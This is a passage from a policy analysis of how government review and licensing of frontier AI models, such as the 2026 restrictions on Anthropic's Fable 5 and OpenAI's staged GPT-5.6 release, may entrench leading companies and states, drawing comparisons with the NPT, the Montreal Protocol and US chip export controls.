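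Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit. If so, the restriction removed one company's product while leaving the same ability on sale elsewhere. EFF, a digital-rights group, objected to the unequal treatment, since other models with similar hacking abilities faced only voluntary review.

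The Commerce Department let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked harmless requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to important models, dedicated staff and significant computing power for testing and research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly wrote that Anthropic had agreed to collaborate on future releases, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

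A company with Anthropic's revenue can afford to lend engineers and chips to the government. If officials come to expect the same from every frontier developer, these contributions will become a fixed cost of entry, even though no law requires them.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI showed the government GPT-5.6 for about a month before announcing the model on 26 June. At the government's request, it first offered the model only to a small group of partners. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that there were around 20 partners and that OpenAI had not expected such severe limits.

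Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the list. Tech Brew reported that Altman told staff in a memo that the government would approve access "customer by customer". Publicly, OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. According to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), the company said that it sent names to officials, who gave feedback. Under all three descriptions, a customer outside the group would have to wait for a product that its competitors might already have.

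CAISI, the federal testing centre, examined GPT-5.6. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on the model's clearance reported that OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington and kept them there to answer questions. Altman also spoke to Lutnick directly, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI put the model on general release on 9 July after making what Altman called "many changes", without saying what they were.

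These delays were short. The table applies the worked example's decay rate to them, so the percentages are illustrations, not estimates of what either company lost.

| Case | What happened | Days without general access | Share of value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Export control three days after release | 19 | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.6 | Limited preview at the government's request | 13 | 2.1% |
| Review under the June order | Government access before trusted partners | Up to 30, plus the time with trusted partners only | Up to 4.8%, plus any further wait |

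For a model worth $2.6 billion, losing 19 days would cost about $80 million. The cost to Anthropic also depends on how many customers switched to another company and stayed, or now hesitate to build on a product that could become unavailable within hours.

Roytburg and Nolan report that OpenAI used 700,000 hours of chip time to attack its own model and find weaknesses. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that is $1.4 million, which would add 1.4 per cent to a $100 million training budget. OpenAI would probably have done much of this testing without any government review. A small developer could pay for the chips more easily than it could spare its best engineers for weeks in Washington.

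Altman told CNBC that he expected the next review to be much smoother because OpenAI now understood the process (Smillie 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). In Carpenter's model of drug approval, familiar companies have an advantage because the regulator has learned about them. Altman described a second advantage, which companies gain by learning about the regulator. Publishing the rules would give everyone much of that knowledge.

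### "Informal" licensing

By late June several critics were calling these arrangements licensing in all but name. Dean Ball, Ramakrishnan's co-author and a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thought the United States had been running an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos. Roytburg and Nolan quote his complaint that it had "no consistent rules or firm boundaries on state power or public transparency". Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it a backdoor licensing regime built from existing legal powers.

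Informal licensing means that developers wait for the government's consent before a release although no law requires a licence. OpenAI's behaviour in June fits this description. Anthropic, by contrast, released Fable 5 without waiting and then received a binding order. Such an order can strengthen informal licensing, because a developer that has seen a competitor lose its best product in ninety minutes has a strong reason to accept the next voluntary request.

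Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called the result a "soft compliance" system. She told Gao (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, that a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides its model is a national security risk. Tech Brew reported that Meta had also come under pressure to submit its models.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours free markets, said the June restrictions escalated the politicisation of AI. In August he predicted, in Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026), that a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" would be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under Joe Biden.

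Ball and Thierer worry mainly about official discretion and only partly about competition, but discretion also affects competition. A statute that sets a deadline, publishes its tests and allows appeals limits what an official can demand, as the tollbooth theory of Djankov and colleagues would suggest. An informal regime has none of these limits. Trump's order states that it creates no right enforceable in court against the government. A developer that thinks officials have treated it unfairly would have to sue under some other law, and its model would lose value in the meantime.

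The same weakness makes it easier for the government to favour one incumbent over another. Anthropic lost a product already on sale, while OpenAI negotiated a staged release two weeks later. The difference may only reflect timing, since OpenAI had not yet launched its model and could see what had happened to Anthropic. Nobody outside the government can check whether it does, because officials published no standard that applied to both companies.

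### The unpublished framework

The June order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary review. On 3 August the White House said they had met the deadline but did not release the result. An official told Axios that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

The next day officials went through the framework with invited companies. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and a variety of smaller companies attended. Gao counted more than ten companies, while Nolan's source described only a handful. Gold (2026) later reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that smaller and open-source developers generally did not take part in the administration's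 conversations.

People briefed at the meeting described the framework to reporters. It covers closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) found no clear definition of "state-of-the-art" or of a national security risk. During the 30-day review, the developer would store the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who used it and limit its own employees' access. Officials from several agencies would conduct the review, and they asked companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

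The limit on employees' access could be the most burdensome condition for a leading company. Developers use their newest models to write code and run research, so losing access for a month slows work on the next model. A challenger whose model fell outside the framework could keep using that model during the month.

It is unclear how much the leading companies knew in advance. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had given feedback on a draft before the deadline. But Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* cites people familiar with the plans who said these companies had not seen the details before the meeting. Both reports can be true if the draft was incomplete or changed later. Either way, three of the companies under review had a chance to shape the rules, unlike a newcomer.

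On 1 September Protect Democracy sued four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records. The group asked for the framework's text, participants, terms and legal basis, but not for the classified tests. It noted that independent software developers had no apparent way to become trusted partners, and that excluded companies could not find out why.

Eight days later, a coalition of more than two dozen groups, ranging from the consumer group Public Citizen to the conservative Americans for Prosperity, wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accepted that the government might withhold some parts for national security, but argued that sharing the rules only with the largest AI companies could enable regulatory capture and entrench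 those companies' models. Many of these groups want strong AI regulation, so they were objecting to the secrecy, not the review.

The White House still had not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By then OpenAI had released Astra, the first model it rated "critical" for hacking ability, after another government review. Altman stressed to Axios that the review was voluntary, but said OpenAI "of course did it."

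October's voluntary Joint Commitment did not change the law, and in early December American developers were still working under arrangements not created by statute. A bipartisan House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would move oversight into a civilian-led federal system. Nolan reports that one of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, argued that oversight belongs in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

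### Restrained incumbents or privileged insiders?

People on both sides of the licensing debate can find support in these events. Defenders of government review can point out that Anthropic and OpenAI lost days of sales on their best models while less advanced companies went on selling theirs. Nobody has reported that the government delayed a start-up's model in the same period, and many companies with weaker models appear likely to remain outside the framework. A rule can entrench leading companies by burdening their competitors, but in its first two months this one burdened the leaders instead.

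Anthropic's closeness to the government also did little to help it in June. The company had worked with officials since April on the approach behind the executive order, and government testers had helped examine Fable 5's safeguards before its release. Anthropic still received an order that did not explain the security concern in detail. At that point there were no rules for any company, large or small, to know.

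In August, a written framework existed, but only selected companies had seen it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that this secrecy favored incumbents. The advantage was somewhat limited, because some smaller companies attended the briefing and attendees heard no clear definition of the main terms. But invited companies could ask questions, and they learned what officials wanted a submission to contain.

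The secrecy harms a company that is about to reach the frontier but not, for now, a start-up too far behind for the rules to apply. A company close to the frontier cannot plan for a classified threshold, tell investors how long a review will take or design its security around conditions it has not read. The June order helps by letting any developer ask whether its model would be covered, but the developer has to approach national security officials first and may reveal its plans before it knows what they will require.

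Permission regimes can therefore burden incumbents first and give them an advantage over newcomers later. What the leaders learned from going first will make later reviews easier for them, while a newcomer will face that burden when it reaches the frontier, unless the government publishes the rules before then. The evidence of a burden on the leaders is much stronger so far because it consists of dated events, while the harm to future challengers is still a prediction. The FDA's faster approvals for familiar companies support that prediction.

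Trusted partners may gain as well. A security company with early access to GPT-5.6 could find and fix its customers' vulnerabilities two weeks before a rival could. If the same large organisations receive every new model first, the review may also entrench companies that do not develop AI. The government has not named the organisations that received Mythos 5 early or explained how it chose them.

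### The exemption for open-weight models

Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, cite three people familiar with the policy who said the framework would not cover open-weight models. Axios also reported that the framework does not restrict these models after release. Open developers would therefore not face conditions they cannot meet, such as withdrawing a model. Nolan reports two opposite predictions about the effect on competition.

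Some expect the exemption to help companies that are trying to catch up, because they avoid the wait, the security conditions and the risk that officials will ask for changes. An open developer could release a model the day it was ready, while a closed competitor's model would spend 30 days under review and lose perhaps 5 per cent of its value.

Others fear that customers will come to prefer closed models because the government has reviewed them. A bank's lawyers might find it easier to defend buying a reviewed product than an unreviewed one. The review would then work like the quality certificates in Akerlof's theory, except that open developers might have no way to earn one. Nolan reports that companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model or what submitting one would mean.

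In the worked example, the closed developer gains overall if the review raises the value of its model by more than about 5 per cent, which offsets the 30-day delay. So far the review is a poor certificate of quality, because customers do not know what the government tests or what counts as passing. The order also mentions only hacking abilities, which are a poor guide to whether a model gives accurate medical or legal answers. This advantage for the closed developer would become more likely if federal agencies or insurers began to require reviewed models.

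The exemption also doesn't distinguish small companies from large ones. Gao lists Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia as the leading companies in the open-weight camp, and all three are far richer than most closed developers. Even a small start-up gets no benefit from the exemption if it keeps its weights private.

The exemption also doesn't follow risk very closely. Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model, reproduced the findings that led the government to act against Fable 5. Dahlkamp and colleagues note that open models did not yet match the best American ones, which gave officials a reason to exempt them in August. That reason will weaken if the gap closes, and the exempted Chinese models are among those that worry US officials most. An open developer therefore cannot count on the exemption lasting until its next model is ready.

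### What nobody can measure yet

The US government has not published how long each developer waited for review, what changes officials asked for or which models they turned away. Without this information, researchers cannot tell whether the American review entrenches the leaders. The companies themselves announced the dates of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, but two cases from the same month cannot show whether reviews take longer for unfamiliar developers.

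Customers' reactions are just as hard to see. Sales figures might show whether businesses moved towards reviewed models after August, but new models arrive every few weeks, so a buyer who switches may just want the better one. Public announcements also leave out any start-up that gave up on a frontier model because its investors could not judge the risk of a review.

OpenAI has been through the process at least twice, but there is no public record of a first-time frontier developer going through it, so their waiting times cannot yet be compared. If a first-time developer waits much longer than OpenAI did for a model with similar abilities, that will be the first direct evidence for the critics' claim that licensing entrenches leading companies.

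## What earlier technology treaties did to the gap between states

The permit regimes in India, China and the United States are national and very new, so they cannot show whether an international regime would preserve the current ranking of states. Two older treaties have longer records. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 let five countries keep nuclear weapons and required every other member to renounce them. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, put the heaviest duties on rich countries and led to a fund that paid poorer ones to comply.

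### Five countries and everyone else

The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China had done so by then, and no other country can qualify by building a weapon later. This is grandfathering, as with the American trunk carriers, but it is stricter because a new airline could at least apply for a certificate.

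Under the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), the five nuclear-weapon states promise not to give anyone else nuclear weapons or help them build any. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material, which the five are not required to do.

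The other members got two promises in return. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to help with the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament. Neither article contains an amount or a date. Some governments had tried to include specific disarmament steps and duties to share technology, but according to New Paradigms Forum's *Evaluating the NPT*, negotiators understood by 1965 that the treaty would not require specific disarmament. The non-nuclear states had much more exact duties. The first of them to join had 180 days to start negotiating an inspection agreement and another 18 months to bring it into force.

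The terms are also hard to change, because an amendment needs the approval of all five nuclear-weapon states as well as a majority of members.

India took part in negotiating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but abstained when the United Nations General Assembly voted on it in 1968, and has never joined. The IAEA's record of the vote lists four votes against and 21 abstentions, including those of Argentina, Brazil and France. Indian diplomats had wanted the nuclear powers to stop adding to their arsenals while other countries held back from acquiring weapons. Instead, countries without nuclear weapons accepted a ban, while countries that had them could build more. Argentina called this "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*. In 1998, Jaswant Singh, who became India's foreign minister that year, called the arrangement nuclear apartheid.

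India also had reasons to keep open the option of building a bomb. It had lost a border war to China in 1962, and China tested its first bomb two years later, in time to qualify as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. Lavoy (2004) writes in *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* that by 1966 India had been working secretly towards a bomb for over a decade. But India's motives do not affect whether its complaint is accurate, which anyone can check against the treaty's text.

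### The suppliers' club and its exception

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The following year seven exporting countries, later known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, began meeting to coordinate their controls. In 1977 they agreed on a list of restricted goods. The treaty did not create this group, and the countries that bought nuclear technology had no vote in it. Many buyers disliked the new limits, which seemed to take back part of what Article IV had promised.

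Gibbons finds in *Supply to Deny* that most major suppliers also began to make nuclear assistance conditional on joining non-proliferation agreements, and that this persuaded some countries to join the NPT. From 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group generally required buyers that the NPT did not recognise as nuclear-weapon states to open all their nuclear facilities to inspection, which India refused to do.

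In September 2008 the group exempted India from that requirement, at the request of the United States. India agreed to separate its civilian reactors from its weapons programme, to let the IAEA inspect the civilian ones, and to continue its pause in nuclear testing. It kept its weapons and stayed outside the NPT. Pakistan wanted similar treatment but did not get it. India has since tried to join the group, but members decide by consensus and China has objected.

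India's rise shows that the rules did not completely fix the ranking of states. But India got its exception because it was a large market and the United States wanted it as a partner in Asia. A small country that had obeyed every rule could not have bargained the same way. Other countries had given up nuclear weapons in exchange for nuclear trade, but India got the trade and kept its weapons. If an AI treaty let the leading states decide on exceptions, the countries they needed most would probably benefit first.

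### How a 25-year treaty became permanent

The NPT, which took effect in 1970, required its members to decide by majority vote after 25 years whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The vote could not end the treaty or change its terms, so the provision was weaker than an ordinary sunset clause. Still, a series of fixed periods would have given non-nuclear states regular chances to demand progress on disarmament. At the 1990 review conference, a group led by Mexico insisted on a ban on all nuclear tests as a condition of extension.

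Most experts doubted that the United States, Britain and Russia could win an indefinite extension of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The American government mobilised its ambassadors in every member country and approached other governments thousands of times. The State Department arranged flights and hotels so that leaders of Pacific island states could vote in New York. On 11 May 1995 the conference extended the treaty indefinitely, without conditions. Members also adopted political commitments, including a goal of finishing a test-ban treaty by 1996. Negotiators finished it on time, but it has still not taken effect.

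Members have since had to rely on review conferences, which are held roughly every five years and work by consensus. The conferences in 2015, 2022 and 2026 all failed to agree on a final document. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) traces the failures to disputes over the Middle East, Ukraine and Iran, so they are only partly evidence of anger about disarmament. The 2026 drafts are more revealing, because an early one contained the principle that indefinite extension does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons, but this was gone by the fourth version, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

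All five original nuclear-weapon states still have their weapons. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, estimates that the world had 12,187 warheads in January 2026, and that Russia and the United States held about 83 per cent of the usable ones. The total was roughly 70,000 in the mid-1980s, so the leading states have disarmed a great deal. But most of the reduction came from the end of the Cold War and deals between Washington and Moscow, and it did not change who was allowed to have the bomb. SIPRI expects the total to start rising again.

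A review date gives the weaker side little bargaining power if that side needs the agreement to continue. When the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came up for extension in 1995, many non-nuclear states wanted more disarmament, but they also wanted their neighbours to stay bound by the treaty.

### Fewer nuclear states than anyone expected

The treaty's defenders point to how few countries have built the bomb. In *The President's News Conference*, Kennedy (1963) feared that the number of nuclear powers, then four, might reach ten by 1970, and that a president in the 1970s could face 15, 20 or 25. There are nine today. Kennedy drew on a secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, who named eight countries that might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973. The table shows the estimates that Lavoy reproduces alongside what happened.

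| Country | Years to a first test, as estimated in 1963 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| China | 0–1 | Tested in 1964 |
| Israel | 2–3 | Has weapons but does not acknowledge them |
| Sweden | 2–3 | Built none |
| India | 4–5 | Tested in 1974 |
| West Germany | 4–5 | Built none |
| Japan | 5–6 | Built none |
| Australia | Unclear | Built none |
| South Africa | Not listed | Built six weapons, then dismantled them |

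Half of the eight countries in the forecast eventually built nuclear weapons, as did Pakistan and North Korea, which were not among the eight. The forecast was therefore less wrong about which countries could build them than about how many would choose to.

Comparing forecasts with results exaggerates what the treaty achieved. Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, so he had reason to stress the danger. McNamara's study rated Japan's motivation to build a bomb as very low unless China's programme changed that. Lavoy describes a 1985 American intelligence assessment that concluded developing countries had weaker incentives to seek the bomb than analysts had once thought. Nuclear power had also lost much of its appeal. The assessment still considered the non-proliferation system a strong force, largely because both superpowers supported it.

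Statistical studies try to isolate the treaty's effect by comparing members with non-members. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that six of 13 such studies linked membership to less proliferation, while seven found mixed results or no significant link. The effect is hard to isolate because countries choose whether to join, and the data don't distinguish between different kinds of members. Some joined because they had never wanted a bomb and would have gone without one anyway. Others wanted one and gave it up under pressure, or joined under one government and regretted it under the next.

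Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to get around this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated how likely each country was to join the treaty in a given year, then matched members with non-members that were similar on this and other measures. Non-members had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 per cent for members. If those chances stayed constant, about half of non-members would pursue weapons within ten years, compared with 11 per cent of members.

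Governments hide their nuclear ambitions, so the matching may have missed the most important factor. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that an unmeasured factor would have to be quite large to reverse their result. CSIS calls the study the most credible statistical answer so far but doubts that anyone can prove cause and effect, because countries did not join the treaty at random.

If the NPT did stop countries from building nuclear weapons, it also preserved the advantage of those that already had them. According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. Of the four countries that became nuclear powers after 1967, India, Israel and Pakistan never signed the treaty, and North Korea withdrew in 2003.

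### What the promise of peaceful technology delivered

The IAEA's technical cooperation programme is the main way the agency itself helps members use nuclear technology. It pays for training, expert advice and equipment, for example to treat cancer, control insect pests or manage groundwater. Getmansky's *Who Gets What from IOs?* found that the programme spent between $45 million and $68 million a year on national projects from 2004 to 2012, in 2009 dollars. The average was about $403,000 per country per year, which is enough to train hospital staff but far too little to build a power reactor, which costs billions.

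Need was only one influence on which countries received aid. Poorer countries were more likely to receive help with health and farming, but help with the nuclear fuel cycle went to relatively well-off members. Countries that disagreed with the United States on policy were more likely to receive aid if they sat on the IAEA's governing board or had accepted tougher inspections. Getmansky interprets this as aid in exchange for cooperation. The data do not include rejected applications, so some of the pattern may reflect which countries applied.

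Governments also sell or give nuclear technology directly, on a much larger scale. Fuhrmann argues in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* that they do this to strengthen allies, fellow democracies and the enemies of their enemies. A country with no strategic value to any supplier could expect little help, despite its rights under Article IV.

But some states without nuclear weapons caught up in civilian technology. Japan and Germany built large nuclear industries, and South Korea, which joined the NPT in 1975, now exports reactors. All three were allies of the United States and had the money and engineers to use what they bought. The treaty therefore preserved the military gap while leaving room for well-connected countries to close the civilian one.

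### Unequal but safer

A country can gain from a treaty that treats it unfairly. Suppose two neighbours both lack nuclear weapons and distrust each other. Each most fears being the only one without them, so both may build them, at great expense, and end up less safe. If inspections assure each that the other isn't building them, both are better off, even though five distant countries keep their arsenals. A committee of the American government, which had an obvious interest in saying so, made a similar point in the Office of the Historian's *Report by the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation*, warning that new arsenals would increase hostility between neighbours and place a wasteful burden on developing countries.

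*Signing Away the Bomb* gives better evidence, since it examines why countries joined. It argues that governments were reluctant to give up nuclear weapons without assurance that others would too, and that signs of an effective system reassured them. Argentina and Brazil, for example, had both shown interest in nuclear weapons, and both abstained in 1968. In 1994 they accepted inspections of all their nuclear facilities, and by 1998 both had joined the NPT.

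This defence assumes that the main danger comes from neighbours, and it is less persuasive when the danger comes from a nuclear power. Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on its territory and joined the NPT in 1994, and Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. Project Syndicate's *Is Nuclear Proliferation Back?* reports that some countries are having second thoughts about non-proliferation, though it argues that the policy works when governments make it a priority.

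India and the treaty's defenders can both be right, because they make different comparisons. India compared its position with that of the five recognised nuclear powers. The defenders compare today's world with one in which 20 or more countries have nuclear weapons. An AI treaty could likewise widen the gap between states and still leave the weaker ones safer than they would have been without it. Those states would have to decide whether the added safety was worth falling further behind.

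### The Montreal Protocol's easier terms for poor countries

The Montreal Protocol began from a similar inequality. Rich countries had used most of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, and poor countries expected to need more of them as they developed. But the treaty gave poor countries easier terms. A developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person each year could delay its cuts by ten years. Later amendments required rich countries to stop producing and using most CFCs by 1996 and developing countries to do so by 2010.

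This test also sorts states into two classes, but by their current circumstances instead of a past date. A developing country whose use rose above the limit would lose the delay, which was temporary for everyone.

India and China stayed out of the Montreal Protocol at first because they did not want to pay to replace equipment over a problem that others had caused. In 1990 members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which covers the extra cost of switching to safer chemicals. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund's executive committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from developed ones, and if they cannot reach consensus, a decision needs a majority of each group. Every country in the United Nations eventually joined the protocol, and the world has phased out nearly all CFCs.

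The fund has paid out more than $4 billion since 1991. That is very roughly $800,000 a year for each qualifying country, only about twice the average from the IAEA's programme. The more important differences were that the money covered a defined cost the treaty itself had imposed, and that the recipients shared control of the money.

The protocol helped the ozone layer, but it had limits as an equaliser between states. It restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, which put some pressure on them to join. Foreign companies held patents on some of the substitutes, and Indian manufacturers complained about the price and terms of the technology. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, was another of Yandle's bootleggers, because it had come to support international controls and stood to sell the replacements.

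### Where the comparisons with AI break down

Countries could give up CFCs and still have refrigerators, because substitutes did the same job. They could give up nuclear weapons and still have nuclear power, although the plants that enrich uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs. With general-purpose AI, the same model may help design both medicines and biological weapons. Sharing the peaceful uses without the dangerous ones is therefore harder than it was under Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and proposals for an AI body modelled on the IAEA would have to address this.

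Lacking access to the best AI could also harm a country more than lacking nuclear weapons does. Japan and South Korea became rich without nuclear weapons, but a country without the best AI might fall behind in science, industry and defence at once. The gap could widen every year if AI speeds up its own development.

A fixed cutoff date like 1 January 1967 would work differently for AI. A bomb from the 1960s can still destroy a city, so a country that had one then kept its advantage. An AI model from 2023 is already far behind current ones, so a treaty that only let leading states keep their existing models would give them little lasting advantage. Entrenchment would come from a continuing right to train new models.

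The Montreal Protocol's grace periods for poor countries are the most attractive feature to copy, but also the hardest. Ozone damage depends on total emissions from all countries, so a few more years of light use in poor countries did limited harm. A single dangerous AI model from any country could do great harm. Lagging states could safely have more time to meet rules on paperwork or audits, but a ten-year exemption from testing models for biological weapons risks would defeat the purpose of the treaty. Giving these states money for testing and computing would carry less of this risk.

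India and China won the fund because their future use of CFCs could have cancelled out everyone else's cuts. Most countries have no such leverage over AI today. They have few advanced chips and no frontier developer, so the leading states could agree on rules without them. But if dangerous models became cheap enough to train almost anywhere, the leading states would need every country's cooperation and would have a reason to pay for it.

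## Licences for chips and models: which countries get access

Leading states already decide who may train a frontier model, without a treaty, by controlling exports of chips. Nearly all advanced AI chips depend on American designs, software or manufacturing tools, and the United States claims the right to control such chips even when a foreign company makes them abroad. A seller may therefore need an export licence, which is government permission to supply a controlled good or technology to foreign users. Officials consider where the chips are going and where the buyer has its headquarters, so their decisions also determine which countries can train large models.

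### Where the chips and the developers are

In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the computing performance in the world's AI clusters and China had 15 per cent, according to Epoch AI. Germany, Japan and France had marginal shares, although they have long been strong in scientific supercomputing. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gives China a lower share, about 11 per cent, because it measures the electrical power of the chips each country owns.

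Epoch AI calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. A data centre in Brazil or Malaysia may therefore belong to an American company. But a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI (2026).

Developers are just as unevenly spread. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted 12 developers with models above the EU's training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Seven were American, three Chinese, one French and one Saudi.

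### The Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, announced a worldwide licensing system on 13 January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) describes its three tiers. The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could buy advanced chips almost without limit. China, Russia, Iran and other countries under American arms embargoes needed licences that officials would normally refuse. All other countries were in the middle tier, including India, Israel, Singapore and some members of the EU and NATO, such as Poland.

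For each middle-tier country, BIS would normally approve exports of up to 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) from 2025 to 2027. TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a TPP of about 15,800, so the allocation equalled roughly 50,000 H100s. Musk's xAI was running twice as many in one American data centre in 2024. Once a country reached its limit, BIS would refuse further applications, according to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025).

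The allocation was also fixed, while global AI computing capacity has grown an estimated 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. At that rate, a fixed stock of chips loses about 90 per cent of its share of the world total in two years.

Companies from the middle tier could apply for a separate authorisation to build larger data centres, but BIS capped these at about 12 months, or one generation, behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need. American and allied companies could get a single authorisation to build almost anywhere if they kept at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in the top tier and put no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside it. An American company with a million H100s could have installed 70,000 of them in India, more than India's national allocation.

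The rule also required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP or more. It exempted open-weight models, and closed models less capable than the most capable open-weight model. BIS claimed the same power over models trained abroad on chips made with American technology, so an Indian developer that trained such a model could have needed a US licence to export it.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, announced that the rule would ensure that the infrastructure for training frontier AI "remains in the United States and closely allied countries". His statement made the aim explicit, whereas critics of OpenAI or Anthropic have to infer that those companies want to keep competitors out. Sullivan's reason was security, mainly the risk that chips would reach China through third countries. That risk was real, but a limit set one generation behind the frontier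 would have restricted law-abiding Indian companies as much as smugglers.

The main requirements were due to start on 15 May 2025, but that month the Trump administration said it would not enforce them, after industry and American partners protested. The rule is therefore good evidence of the caps a government may design when it can license computing power by country, but not of their effects. The protests also show that the interests of leading companies and leading states can differ, because a cap that protects America's lead also reduces American companies' sales.

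### From shipping chips to renting them

The Trump administration dropped the tiers but kept licensing by nationality. In January 2026 it eased sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, but an exporter had to show that the computing power it sent there would not exceed half of what it had shipped to customers in the United States, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Under such a ratio, the cap on China's purchases rises only as fast as sales to American customers. In guidance dated 31 May, BIS (2026) confirmed that a company whose ultimate parent is in China needs a licence wherever the chips are going.

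A Chinese developer could still rent time on chips that someone else had legally installed in, say, Malaysia. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies from China or other embargoed countries. That limit equals about 760 H100s, far fewer than a frontier training run needs. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. Data centres already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

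The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS thinks buyers there may pass them on to China. It exempts qualifying buyers with American headquarters, as long as the supplier reports the sale. A qualifying American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply. The exemption is defensible because American courts can reach American companies more easily, but it also gives companies from the leading state an advantage over local companies in their own market.

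The November rule formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the licence category for model weights. The Commerce Department can still restrict models by other means, as it did in June when it stopped foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with a letter to one company.

### Do the controls widen the gap?

Amodei calls American controls on chips and chipmaking equipment a major contributor to the country's lead over China. His company, Anthropic, competes with Chinese developers, so he has an interest in the policy. But the founder of one of those competitors, DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng, made a similar point in 2024, when he told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that his company's problem had never been money, only the ban on advanced chips.

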